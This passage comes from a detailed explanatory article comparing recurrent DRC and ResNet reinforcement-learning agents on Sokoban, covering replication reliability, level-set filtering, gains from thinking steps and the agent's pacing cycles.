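The DRC's advantage is slightly smaller when measured by average return, which also depends on how quickly an agent finishes. The DRC's return was 9.58 after 100 million steps and 10.21 after 500 million. If the ResNet improved steadily between the measured points, it took roughly 800 million steps to reach the first return and 1.8 billion to reach the second, about 8 and 3.5 times as many as the DRC.

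These ratios are approximate. With 1,000 test levels, chance makes a score near 95% uncertain by about 1.3 points in either direction. If the target score were that much higher or lower, the ResNet would have reached it anywhere between about 700 million and 1.4 billion steps, so the tenfold saving could easily be sevenfold or fourteenfold.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. It fell linearly to a hundredth of its starting value over 2 billion steps. Networks usually improve as the rate falls, because large changes to the weights stop undoing earlier progress. The ResNet reached 97.9% at the end of this schedule, while the DRC reached the same score when the rate was still about three quarters of its starting value. This suggests that fourfold is, if anything, an underestimate of the DRC's advantage. However, a schedule that ended at 500 million steps might have raised the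 ResNet's score at that point above 93.1%, and it might have improved the DRC's score too.

The ResNet was also still improving when training stopped. Over the last billion steps, its unsolved levels fell from 46 to 21, while the DRC's fell from 8 to 7. The DRC had little room left to improve on this test, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that the ResNet had nearly caught up in general ability. The two agents differ much more on the medium levels.

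### How reliable is the replication?

Each score in the replication's table comes from one network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each type from different random starting weights, then picked one DRC and one ResNet for their main results, so the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. They plotted the median and range of all five runs separately. The curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with those from 2019, but DRC(1,1) did not match the original. The team's training was also less stable, with large swings in the solve rate over time.

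The result was hard to reproduce. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier version of the work, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) thank two of the original researchers for answering many questions about the training set-up. The replication is therefore not completely independent, but it used a different implementation of the training method and a new implementation of the game. Because the gap also appears in the second implementation, a programming error in DeepMind's ResNet is unlikely to explain it.

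The FAR.AI team also tuned the training settings on both networks. The learning curve of the replication's ResNet matched that of the 2019 ResNet, which suggests that the 2019 ResNet wasn't slow mainly because DeepMind had chosen settings to suit the DRC. Both networks shared a single group of settings, though, so tuning for the ResNet alone might have found better ones.

Chung and colleagues wrote their own version of the DRC. Averaged over three runs, it solved 68% of levels after 20 million steps and 92% after 50 million, compared with 80% and 93% for the original. Anokhin and colleagues list its score at 50 million steps as 91.3% on the unfiltered test set, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 12-point gap at 20 million steps is large for two versions of one network, but much smaller than the 66-point gap between the original DRC and ResNet at the same stage.

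### Is the ResNet a slow example of a feedforward network?

Other feedforward networks have learned Sokoban faster than the 2019 ResNet. Chung and colleagues trained one with residual blocks as a baseline for their own agent. After 50 million steps it solved 56.7% of levels, compared with 45% for the 2019 ResNet and 92% for the DRC they trained. They chose the baseline's settings based on its final solve rate in Sokoban, so this comparison is less open to the objection about tuning.

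On a machine with two A100 graphics processors, the feedforward baseline took about one day to train and the DRC about two, so the feedforward network could have played roughly twice as many steps in the same time. This would offset only part of the DRC's advantage, since the DRC needed four to ten times fewer steps in the replication. Extra steps in Sokoban take only computing time, but when an agent learns on a physical machine, each step may also cause wear and require supervision.

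A much larger improvement came in 2026. After 50 million steps, Anokhin and colleagues' best feedforward network solved 93.0% of the unfiltered test levels, and their best recurrent network solved 98.7%. Both networks used the largest of three computing budgets, and each score is an average of three runs. The feedforward score is more than double that of the 2019 ResNet after the same number of steps, and higher than that of the replication's ResNet after twice as many.

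Much of the ResNet's slowness therefore comes from its particular design, amount of computation and training, rather than from the lack of memory that all feedforward networks share. The tenfold saving is a difference between two specific networks, not a general measure of the value of recurrence. The recurrent networks did better in each of these newer comparisons, but their lead varied from about 6 to about 35 points.

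### Boxworld, MiniPacman and a maze

Guez and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. In Boxworld, the player uses coloured keys to open boxes of the same colour, which contain more keys, until one leads to the goal. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the level impossible to finish. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. The DRC came close to 100% by 1 billion steps, and several methods eventually became almost perfect, so the DRC's advantage was mainly that it learned faster.

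In MiniPacman, the DRC again learned faster than the ResNets tested and reached a higher score. The ghosts that chase the player move partly at random, which makes an exact plan many moves long less useful. The DRC's lead is therefore less likely to depend entirely on planning long sequences of moves.

The team also tested navigation through a 32 by 32 grid with obstacles, comparing the DRC with a plain convolutional network of similar size and computation rather than with a ResNet. The DRC solved 30% of mazes after 1 million steps and 99% after 10 million, compared with 3% and 90% for the plain network. A value iteration network, which has a route-planning method built into its structure, learned fastest at first. It solved 80% after 1 million steps but finished slightly behind the DRC at 97%. It had only about 20,000 parameters, while the DRC had 4.4 million. A design that closely fits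 the problem can therefore learn even faster than the DRC, though the same type of network solved only 12% of Sokoban levels after 20 million steps.

These results show that the DRC's fast learning is not limited to box-pushing. They are weaker evidence about recurrence, because the team used settings tuned on the DRC in Sokoban for all the other games. If those settings put the ResNet at a disadvantage in Sokoban, they may also have done so in Boxworld and MiniPacman.

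### Learning from few levels

How often an agent sees the same level depends on the number of training levels as well as the number of steps. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so 1 billion steps contain at least 8.3 million episodes. With 900,000 training levels, the agent plays each one at least nine times on average. With 10,000 levels, it would play each at least 830 times on average, and with 1,000 levels, at least 8,300 times. With so few levels, it could do well by memorising what works in each one, without learning much that applies to new levels.

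Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels. They measured the solve rate on the training levels and on a shared set of unseen levels. The difference between the two rates is the generalisation gap, and a large gap means much of what the network learned works only on familiar levels.

With 10,000 training levels, the generalisation gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also solved more of the unseen levels at every training set size, even though it has more parameters and so more capacity to memorise. Results were similar in Boxworld, with training sets of about 22,000, 5,000 or 800 levels.

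Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets. In ordinary supervised learning, a smaller training set is usually easier to memorise, but a reinforcement learning agent has to solve a level itself before it can learn from the success. The researchers suggest that a large collection includes enough easy levels for the agent to learn skills it can use on harder ones. In a small collection, the gap in difficulty between the easy and harder levels may be too large.

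DRC(3,3) may have appeared to generalise better only because it was better at finding solutions during training. The team tested this by training both networks to copy an expert agent's moves, which removes the need to discover solutions. On small sets of levels, the two networks made similar numbers of errors on the training data, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on unseen levels. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from better exploration.

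The experiment does not show that recurrence reduces the need for different levels, because DRC(1,1) is also recurrent and still had a gap of 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) has two more layers, two more ticks and more computation per step than DRC(1,1), and any of these could have caused the improvement.

It is also unclear from these results how the ResNet would do. It has more parameters than DRC(3,3) and does about as much arithmetic, so if larger networks generalise better in these games, it might also have a small gap. But the DRC applies the same weights three times in each step, which could help it learn general rules, while each of the ResNet's convolutions has its own weights and might fit individual levels more closely. The ResNet solves 97.9% of unseen levels after training on 900,000 levels, so it generalises well with that much data, but this is little evidence of how well it would generalise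 after training on 10,000.

A direct test would train the ResNet and DRC(3,3) on the same 10,000 levels and record each agent's solve rates on those levels and on unseen ones throughout training. It would ideally compare their scores on unseen levels at points where they solve equal shares of the training levels. Otherwise, the ResNet might show a small gap between training and unseen levels only because it learns slowly and hasn't yet memorised the training levels.

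## Does the gap widen on harder levels?

In percentage points, the gap is much wider on harder levels. After 2 billion steps of training on unfiltered levels, the replication's DRC(3,3) led its ResNet by 1.4 points on unfiltered levels, 17.2 on medium levels and 16.6 on hard ones. But when the two agents have equal scores on unfiltered levels, their scores on medium levels are fairly close too. The DRC's lead on harder levels may therefore mostly reflect better play overall, rather than a special advantage on levels that need long plans.

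The way DeepMind chose the harder levels could also affect the comparison, because the team used DRC agents to select them.

### How DeepMind made the medium and hard sets

To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) agent whose state they reset at every environment step, so it kept no information from earlier steps. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels with the 2017 program and kept the ones that this agent failed ten times in a row. The medium and unfiltered sets share only about 120 levels out of 1.5 million.

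The ten attempts can turn out differently because the agent draws its moves at random from its policy. If it solves a level half the time, its chance of failing all ten attempts is about 1 in 1,000, so the level almost never enters the medium set. If it solves a level one time in ten, that chance is about 35%. The medium set therefore consists mostly of levels that the agent solved rarely or never.

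To build the hard set, the team trained a DRC(3,3), with its memory intact, on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then went through a separate collection of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this agent failed ten times, so both agents had failed every hard level.

The "medium" and "hard" labels thus depend on which levels two particular networks failed to solve. The team did not select levels by solution length or the number of ways to get stuck, so a hard level doesn't necessarily need a longer plan than a medium one.

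### Which agent could the filters favour?

Choosing levels that one agent failed puts that agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of levels, but never the same ones. On the levels the first agent failed, it would score 0% and the second would score 100%, although they are equally good overall. Real agents fail many of the same levels, so the effect is weaker, but it should still lower the scores of agents similar to the one used to choose the levels.

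Like the ResNet, the medium filter carries no state from one step to the next. Some levels may be hard mainly for agents that must replan from scratch at every move. If so, the medium set overrepresents those levels and exaggerates the DRC's lead.

In other respects the filter is closer to DRC(3,3), with the same kind of encoder and gated layer. It is also far shallower than the ResNet, with three convolutions in sequence compared with 27. Resetting its state also disabled its board-wide summary, which the network computes from its previous output. The filter may have failed to solve some medium levels only because it couldn't relate distant parts of the board well enough, which should be less of a problem for the ResNet.

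The hard levels were selected because a DRC(3,3) failed to solve them, which probably puts the replication's DRC(3,3) at a disadvantage. The filtering agent trained on medium levels, so it should have been stronger than the replication's agents, which trained only on unfiltered levels. Still, two networks of the same design probably fail many of the same levels, so the hard set may understate the DRC's lead over the ResNet.

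### Scores on medium and hard levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested both agents on the medium validation set at four points in training:

| Environment steps | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium | Gap on medium levels | Gap on unfiltered levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.6% | 47.9% | 29.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 500 million | 39.7% | 66.6% | 26.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 1 billion | 50.0% | 70.4% | 20.4 points | 3.8 points |
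| 2 billion | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 points | 1.4 points |

Between 100 million and 2 billion steps, the gap between the agents shrank by about two fifths on medium levels and about four fifths on unfiltered levels. Both agents were still improving on medium levels at the end of training. Over the last billion steps, the DRC gained 6.2 points on medium levels but only 0.1 on unfiltered levels, so its unfiltered score, already near 99%, barely reflected this further learning.

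Average return shows a similar pattern. On medium levels, the ResNet's return rose from −6.59 after 100 million steps to 1.16 after 2 billion, while the DRC's rose from −0.98 to 4.52. The DRC had already reached 2.62 after 500 million steps, more than the ResNet reached after 2 billion.

Measured in training steps, though, the DRC's lead is about as large on medium levels as on unfiltered ones. If the ResNet improved steadily between the measured points, it took about 900 million steps to reach the score on medium levels that the DRC had after 100 million, or nine times as many. On unfiltered levels, it took ten times as many steps to match the DRC's score at the same point. The DRC would have needed about 350 million steps to reach the ResNet's final score on medium levels, roughly a sixth of the ResNet's training, compared with a quarter on unfiltered levels.

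On the hard set, the fully trained DRC solved 42.8% of levels and the ResNet 26.2%. With 3,332 levels, the margin of error on each score is less than two points, so the difference between these two networks is real. The filter probably biased the comparison in the opposite direction. Much higher scores are possible, since a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) policy solved 94% of the hard set in the 2019 work, although it took ten hours.

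Whether the gap "widens" depends on the measure. These are the scores after 2 billion steps:

| Level set | ResNet solved | DRC(3,3) solved | Gap | ResNet failures for each DRC failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1.4 points | 3.0 |
| Medium | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 points | 1.7 |
| Hard | 26.2% | 42.8% | 16.6 points | 1.3 |

Both agents score too close to 100% on unfiltered levels for a 17-point gap to be possible, while the harder sets leave room for one. But the ratio of failures shrinks, from three ResNet failures for every DRC failure on unfiltered levels to 1.3 on hard ones. Both measures are valid, but a wider gap in points doesn't by itself show that the DRC is especially good at hard levels, because any two agents of unequal skill could produce the same pattern as levels get harder.

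### Comparing agents with equal unfiltered scores

A sharper test is to compare a ResNet and a DRC that solve the same share of unfiltered levels. If the carried state mainly helps with long plans, the DRC should do better than an equally skilled ResNet once the levels get harder. The replication's results contain two such pairs:

| Unfiltered levels solved | ResNet, medium levels solved | DRC(3,3), medium levels solved |
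|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 50.0% (after 1 billion steps) | 47.9% (after 100 million steps) |
| 97.9% | 59.4% (after 2 billion steps) | 66.6% (after 500 million steps) |

At an unfiltered score of 95.4%, the ResNet is 2.1 points ahead on medium levels, while at 97.9% the DRC is 7.2 points ahead. Both differences are much smaller than the gaps of 17 to 29 points between equally trained agents, so most of the DRC's lead on medium levels is associated with its higher unfiltered score. The result at 97.9% is still consistent with a moderate DRC advantage that appears only in stronger agents.

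The matching is inexact because chance can easily shift each unfiltered score by about a point. Between unfiltered scores of 95.4% and 97.9%, each extra point went with about 4 more points on medium levels for the ResNet and 7 or 8 for the DRC. A one-point matching error could therefore account for more than the whole difference in the first pair and most of the difference in the second. Both agents played the same 1,000 levels, which should cancel some but not all of this error.

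All four medium scores also come from one training run per design. Training was unstable, so a slightly earlier or later checkpoint might have scored differently.

The agents in each pair also differ in learning rate. In the first pair, the DRC's rate was at 95% of its starting value and the ResNet's at about half. In the second, the DRC's was at 75% and the ResNet's at 1%. A high rate may hurt an agent more on levels that a single bad push can make unsolvable. If so, the DRC's scores on medium levels are too low for a fair comparison, and its advantage might be larger than it appears in either pair.

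On the other hand, the ResNet had four to ten times as much experience by the time it matched the DRC, so it had met many more of the rare difficult levels in the unfiltered training set. This could have raised its medium score relative to its unfiltered one, so here too the comparison may understate how well the DRC would do with equal practice. But training the DRC for longer would also raise its unfiltered score, and the agents would no longer match.

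Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted the medium scores of many checkpoints against their unfiltered scores, and against their hard scores. The ResNet and DRC(3,3) checkpoints follow about the same curve, with the DRC further along it. The researchers called this counterintuitive and concluded that, for a given unfiltered score, recurrent networks are not comparatively better at harder levels.

That conclusion fits the first pair better than the second. The plot covers the full range of unfiltered scores, so the last five points take up a narrow strip at its edge, where the curve is very steep and a 7-point difference in medium scores would be hard to see. The other half of the plot is more informative because medium and hard scores are more spread out. There too, networks with similar scores on one set had similar scores on the other.

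If the filters were strongly biased, the DRC should have done worse than the ResNet on hard levels for a given medium score, because the medium filter had no memory and the hard filter was a DRC(3,3). The replication team saw no such difference in this second comparison. The biases may be small, or a real advantage for the DRC on hard levels may have offset them.

The smaller DRC(1,1) is a slight exception to the common curve and does worse than the other two designs. This may be because the medium filter was also a DRC(1,1), apart from the state resets, so the set may contain many levels that suit this design badly. But the replication's DRC(1,1) also failed to match the 2019 learning curve, so a training problem could be the cause. In either case, carrying state was not enough to give it an advantage on harder levels.

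### Why the equal-score test is weak

Some of the agreement between unfiltered and medium scores comes from the way DeepMind made the sets. Both kinds of level come from the same generator, so some unfiltered levels would also have passed the medium filter. The final DRC failed 23.4% of medium levels but only 0.7% of unfiltered ones. If a share $q$ of unfiltered levels is of the medium kind, then

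$$q \times 23.4\% \le 0.7\%,$$

so $q$ is at most about 3%. This is a rough limit, because the 0.7% comes from only seven failures.

If these levels made up 3% of the unfiltered test, they would account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points that the final ResNet lost on it. An agent that solves nearly all the easy levels loses most of its points on difficult ones, so two agents with equal unfiltered scores near 100% will tend to have similar medium scores, whatever their designs. The test could still detect a large advantage specific to harder levels, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

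The comparison also can't cover the DRC at its strongest, because there is no equally skilled ResNet. The ResNet never solved more than 97.9% of unfiltered levels, while the DRC solved 99.2% halfway through training and improved on medium levels after that.

The equal-score test also does not show why the DRC leads overall. Recurrence could make an agent better at every kind of level, in which case the DRC would stay on the common curve but move along it faster. The test is evidence only against the narrower idea that recurrence helps mainly on the hardest levels.

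The 2026 matched-compute study by Anokhin and colleagues reports solve rates only on unfiltered levels, so it doesn't show whether the gap widens on harder ones. Its best feedforward network solves 93.0% of unfiltered levels and its best recurrent network solves 98.7%. If both followed the replication's curve, they would solve roughly 40% and just under 70% of medium levels, respectively. Testing the trained networks on the medium set would check these estimates, and would compare more closely matched designs than the 2019 ResNet and DRC.

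### Training on medium levels

All the ResNet's scores on medium and hard levels come from agents trained on unfiltered levels. At most about 3% of the 900,000 unfiltered training levels, or about 27,000, are medium levels, while the medium training set has 450,000. The agents therefore had little practice on the kind of level where they differ most.

Training on medium levels makes a large difference for the DRC. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained DRC(3,3) on medium levels, and after 1 billion steps it solved 91.5% of held-out medium levels. The replication's DRC(3,3) solved 70.4% after the same number of steps on unfiltered levels. The two teams used slightly different networks and implementations, but the 21-point difference is as large as the gap between the replication's DRC and ResNet at that stage. Guez and colleagues' best score on hard levels, 80%, also came from an agent trained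 on medium levels, the larger DRC(9,1).

Neither team reported a ResNet trained directly on medium levels. Such a network might catch up with enough training, since the ResNet's medium score was still rising by about 9 points per billion steps when the replication ended. It might also learn very slowly, because it would have few successes to learn from at first. Even after 100 million steps on easier levels, the ResNet solved fewer than one medium level in five. Training on unfiltered levels first would avoid some of this difficulty.

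### More boxes than in training

Levels also get harder with more boxes, because each extra box is another obstacle and adds ways to reach a deadlock. Guez and colleagues tested DRC agents trained only on four-box levels with up to seven boxes on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, and it solved fewer than 80%. In a similar test, the performance of the 2017 agent with a learned model had fallen by 34%, although it had a built-in way to look ahead.

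DRC(3,3) had therefore learned something more general than how to handle four boxes. The result can't show that recurrence was the reason, because DRC(1,1) also carries its state between steps and did much worse. DRC(3,3) has more layers, more ticks and a higher starting score than DRC(1,1). The team did not report how the ResNet performed with extra boxes.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried the DRC on collections of Sokoban levels from outside the Boxoban set, using the modified readout that accepts boards of any size. The DRC solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original 10 by 10 limit, and 64 of 484 that exceeded it in both directions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. Results varied widely between collections. It solved 87% of a collection made for children and none of the 50 levels in one called "Sokoban".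 These scores are again for the DRC alone, although the ResNet could have played the smaller levels without a new readout.

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones, including a game of carrying boxes to targets and the light-switching puzzle Lights Out. A network that repeated one block several times before each action reached a higher final score than deep residual networks on four of five tasks. It carried no state between steps, so its advantage came from computation within each step. The Sokoban DRC combines this kind of computation with memory.

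## What does the recurrent agent gain from extra computation before it moves?

DRC(3,3) solves about 5 percentage points more medium levels when it can compute for a few steps before its first move, while the board stays the same. The ResNet can't gain from these thinking steps because it carries no state from one step to the next.

### Ticks and thinking steps

Ticks and thinking steps both add computation. The network runs its ticks during training as well as at test time, so its weights adapt to the number of ticks. Researchers add thinking steps only at test time, when the weights are fixed.

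Each thinking step adds a full environment step's computation, which is three ticks, or nine applications of a recurrent layer. With six thinking steps, the network runs 21 ticks before its first move instead of three. The longest chain of convolutions between the starting picture and that move grows from 11 to 65.

Guez and colleagues gave the agent extra computation by replacing its first moves with an action that does nothing, while Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fed the network the first observation several times before letting it play. Neither network was trained with forced pauses, so a gain means that the network's ordinary computation keeps producing something useful when it runs for longer than usual. Training did include somewhat similar situations, though, because the board also stays almost the same for several steps when the agent walks across an open area towards a box.

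In the replication, DRC(1,1) also solved more medium levels when given thinking steps, although each step added only one tick. Benefiting from thinking steps therefore does not require several ticks per step.

### How many more levels the agent solves

In 2019, Guez and colleagues tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. The solve rate rose by about 5 percentage points. A flat LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve, so carrying state between steps is not enough by itself. The flat LSTM doesn't store its memory in the shape of the board, and it was also much weaker at Sokoban. Either difference could explain why the extra steps didn't help it.

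Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test on all 50,000 medium validation levels. DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of them without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 points. They tried up to sixteen steps, and the solve rate was highest at six.

The net gain hides changes in both directions. This is how the levels divide when the same network plays them with and without six thinking steps:

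| | Solved with six thinking steps | Not solved with six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without them | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| Not solved without them | 6.9% | 16.5% |

With extra time before moving, the agent solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without the extra time, but failed about 3% of those it had solved. On 19% of all levels, it succeeded both times but earned a higher return after thinking, usually because it took fewer moves. On 5% it succeeded both times but earned a lower return, and on half of all levels the return was identical.

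The 2.2% of levels spoiled by extra computation suggest that the DRC's procedure can move away from a good plan as well as towards one. A textbook search algorithm would rarely give a worse answer with more time. The DRC may differ because training never rewarded it for holding a finished plan steady while nothing happened on the board.

### Why waiting cannot help the ResNet

If the board stays the same for ten steps, the ResNet computes the same move probabilities ten times. The DRC carries a state from step to step that can keep changing even when the board doesn't, and its first move depends on that state. This difference follows from the architectures. On a graph of solve rate against thinking time, a horizontal line for the ResNet represents a single measurement.

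A ResNet can use more computation if its designers add layers or if a search program uses its policy to decide which moves to try first. Both changes produce a different system, while the DRC can use thinking steps without any change to its weights.

On medium levels, the fully trained DRC is 17.2 points ahead of the ResNet without any thinking steps, so the gain from those steps doesn't explain its lead. Six thinking steps add 4.7 points, widening the lead to 21.9.

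The 4.7 points measure the benefit of extra time at the start for an agent that already computes over time. The DRC updates its state on every move, including all the moves it makes on the way to the first box, even when nobody forces it to wait. In the 2026 experiments of Anokhin and colleagues, a recurrent agent with two layers started with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up over the next few environment steps and played almost equally well. An agent that already gets most of the time it needs from ordinary moves will gain little from a few extra steps, however much it depends on its carried state. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that computing over time accounts for about a quarter of the benefit of recurrence.

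### Fewer greedy first moves

Much of the improvement seems to come from levels on which the agent would otherwise push a box too soon. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe one medium level in detail, labeling the boxes A to D and the matching targets a to d.

Without thinking steps, the agent begins by pushing box C one square to the right. It then goes back and pushes A onto target a. In this order, pushing A blocks B's path to target b and makes the level unsolvable. The agent pushes C and D onto their targets, then mostly stays still until time runs out. With six thinking steps, it pushes A onto a first, which leaves room for B, and it solves the level.

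The first push of C looks harmless, and the agent gets three of the four boxes onto targets. It earns 3 points for those boxes but loses 12 over 120 steps, for a total of −9. An agent that solved the same level in 40 moves would earn 10.

The team chose this level from the first ten in its category, so it shows that this behavior can happen but not how often it does. They also measured how long the agent took to get each box onto a target. Averaged over all levels, every box arrived sooner with thinking steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, haste had been the problem. There, the first three boxes arrived later than they did without thinking steps, and the fourth arrived earlier.

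The delay of the first three boxes is more informative than the figure for the fourth, which may be based on few cases. Without thinking steps, the agent failed these levels, so it never had all four boxes on targets at once. A fourth box therefore counts in the average only if it reached a target after another box had left one.

Greedy play may be a reasonable strategy rather than a defect of training. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, and later rewards count for less, so an agent with limited computing power may get more reward on average by acting quickly and failing some levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that this is why the network is "impatient". On this reading, thinking steps reveal an ability that the agent doesn't always use in normal play, where the extra time would lower its reward.

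Extra thinking steps can also lead to a worse order of moves. On another level, the agent without thinking steps moves box C out of the way, places A and B, then places C and D on its way back down. After six thinking steps, it places B first and has to walk back for A. It still solves the level but takes longer.

### When the effect appears in training

The agent acquires most of its ability to use extra thinking steps early in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout training and measured how many more levels each copy solved with eight thinking steps than with none. The gain was already strong after 70 million environment steps, 3.5% of the full training run.

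In a DRC(3,3) that Bush and colleagues trained separately, the benefit of extra thinking steps appeared early in training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The copies that solved the most additional levels with these steps also tended to be those whose activations best allowed a probe to predict the agent's future moves. In the fully trained agent, the probe's predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks that five thinking steps provide. The extra time therefore improves something that resembles a plan, and the agent starts to benefit from it at about the point in training when such a plan appears.

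After the first 70 million steps, the gain kept growing on hard levels until the end of training but slowly shrank on medium levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues offer two reasons for the decline. The network gets better at choosing moves quickly, so it needs less time on medium levels, and it may also learn to take extra time on its own when needed.

A simpler possibility is that the gain grows and then shrinks as the agent improves. Extra time can only help on levels that the agent fails but nearly solves. An agent has few such levels if it fails or solves almost everything, so the gain should be largest somewhere in between. The DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end of training, but only 42.8% of hard levels by then. The same pattern could therefore explain both trends, with the gain past its peak on medium levels and still growing on hard ones.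 If so, the gain on hard levels should also begin to shrink with enough further training.

### Which levels need more time

If thinking steps extend a search, levels with longer solutions should need more thinking steps. To test this, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the medium levels by the fewest thinking steps DRC(3,3) needed to solve them, then compared the lengths of the groups' optimal solutions, found with A\*. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

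The relation to A\*'s own effort was much weaker. The number of positions A\* had to examine before it found a solution rose only slightly with the number of thinking steps, and the results were noisy.

The weak relation may be due more to A\* than to the network. The team's A\* program uses the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target to choose which position to examine next. That sum is misleading when two boxes are close to the same target, or when a wall stands between a box and the target next to it, and the program then examines many useless positions. A network that has learned to recognise such arrangements could avoid examining those positions. The length of the optimal solution doesn't depend on the search method, so it better measures how far ahead a player has to look.

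DRC(1,1) solved more levels with more time, but in its case the levels that needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller network has a limited capacity to plan. It uses extra time to correct mistakes on levels of ordinary length rather than to plan further ahead.

### Walking in circles

The agent has no thinking steps during training or normal play, but it can get something similar by walking around without touching a box. In one of the replication's case studies, the agent walks up and down the level several times before it pushes a box, then solves the level. When given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

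Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behaviour pacing. To measure how common it is, they counted cycles, which are stretches of play that return the game to an earlier position. They found 13,702 on the medium validation levels, excluding cycles that only repeated another cycle's positions. If they used all 50,000 levels, that is slightly more than one cycle for every four levels.

Most cycles start within the first five steps, when the agent has had the least time to compute. Giving the agent six thinking steps before it moves removes about 75% of these early cycles. In DRC(1,1), it removes about 60%.

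The team then replaced each cycle of $N$ steps with $N$ thinking steps, during which the agent stood still at the point where the cycle began, and let it play on. This removed any benefit of the walk itself and left only the computing time. In at least 60% of cases, the agent went through exactly the same positions for the next 30 steps as it had after the real cycle. This criterion is strict, because a single different move counts as a failure and 30 moves is the full length of a typical solution to an unfiltered level.

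Standing still also met whatever need had led the agent to cycle. In 87% of cases the agent did not start a new cycle immediately after the thinking steps, and in 82% it did not start one for another $N$ steps.

Finally, a probe tracked how the plan changes during a cycle. It reads the agent's intended box pushes from its activations, and these readings were compared with the pushes that followed. The F1 score is 100% when the probe predicts every push and no others. It rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles, and by 0.84 points per step at the same points in other levels, where the agent was not in a cycle. So the plan improves about two thirds faster during cycles.

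### Does the agent pace in order to compute?

These results make it very unlikely that the cycles are a meaningless habit, because a habit unconnected with computation would not mostly disappear after the agent stands still for a few steps. It is harder to tell whether the agent walks in circles to gain time, or does so for some other reason and gains time as a result.

The most serious alternative explanation for the cycles is indecision. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths. The agent took three steps to the right, walked back to its starting point and went left. This counts as a cycle under the team's definition, but the natural explanation is that the network started on one plan and then switched to the other.

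Indecision would produce nearly all the same evidence. It would be most common at the start of a level, when the plan is least settled, and thinking steps would remove it by letting the plan settle before the agent moved. The plan would change quickly during a cycle caused by indecision, and a wait of the same length could replace the cycle, since the cycle returns the agent to where it started. The plan might also improve faster during cycles if the agent mostly cycles in levels where its first plan is poor, because those plans have more room to improve.

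Waiting reduces the agent's discounted reward. Suppose the agent walks in a circle for six steps and then solves a level in 30 moves, placing the boxes at even intervals. With a discount of 3% per step, the ten points for finishing are worth 3.3 at the start of the level instead of 4.0. The delay of the other rewards and the six extra penalties bring the total loss to about 1.3 points. By the same count, solving a level that the agent would otherwise fail is worth nearly 5 points, partly because it ends the penalties early.

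Pacing for six steps is therefore worthwhile only where it raises the chance of success by about a quarter. On medium levels, six thinking steps raise the solve rate by less than 5 points on average, so an agent that paced on every level would do worse overall, and training should discourage this. Pacing could still help if the agent did it only on levels where the gain is large enough. The observed rate of about one cycle per four levels is compatible with this kind of selection, but it doesn't show that the agent picks the levels where time helps most. Shorter cycles would need a smaller gain to be worthwhile.

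If the network paces deliberately, its activations might show a trace of that. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle, and they concluded that the network probably does not represent whether it is pacing. But the probe's training data left out the first five steps of each level, when most cycles begin, so the probe may have had few good examples. A network could also pace without representing that it is pacing. It might not strongly favor any push until its plan is ready, and move around in the meantime.

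Some cycles are certainly not useful pauses. On one medium training level, DRC(3,3) tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box on, pushes it off again to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. More time does not resolve the conflict, although Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that such cases are rare. A quarter of early cycles also remain after six thinking steps. The researchers accept that some cycles are accidental and suggest that DRC(1,1), with its lower figure of 60%, has more of them because it plans less well.

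The ResNet could serve as a control. It gains nothing by returning to an earlier position, because the same board gives it the same move probabilities. Its cycles on the same levels would show how often a fairly strong agent goes in circles by accident. Examining the DRC's plan during each cycle would also help. If the plan first matches the agent's walk and then changes, a change of plan explains the cycle. If the walk matches no plan at any point, pacing to gain time for computation is the better explanation.

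Current evidence indicates that the agent benefits from the time it spends in cycles, and that thinking steps can replace most of these cycles. Training plausibly taught the network to move in cycles because of this benefit, but that is less certain.

### Larger boards

Levels outside the training distribution show how far extra time can take the network. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave DRC(3,3) between 2 and 128 thinking steps on the Sokoban collections from outside the Boxoban set. In most collections, two to four steps helped a little and more did not:

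| Collection | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result with thinking steps | Steps at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
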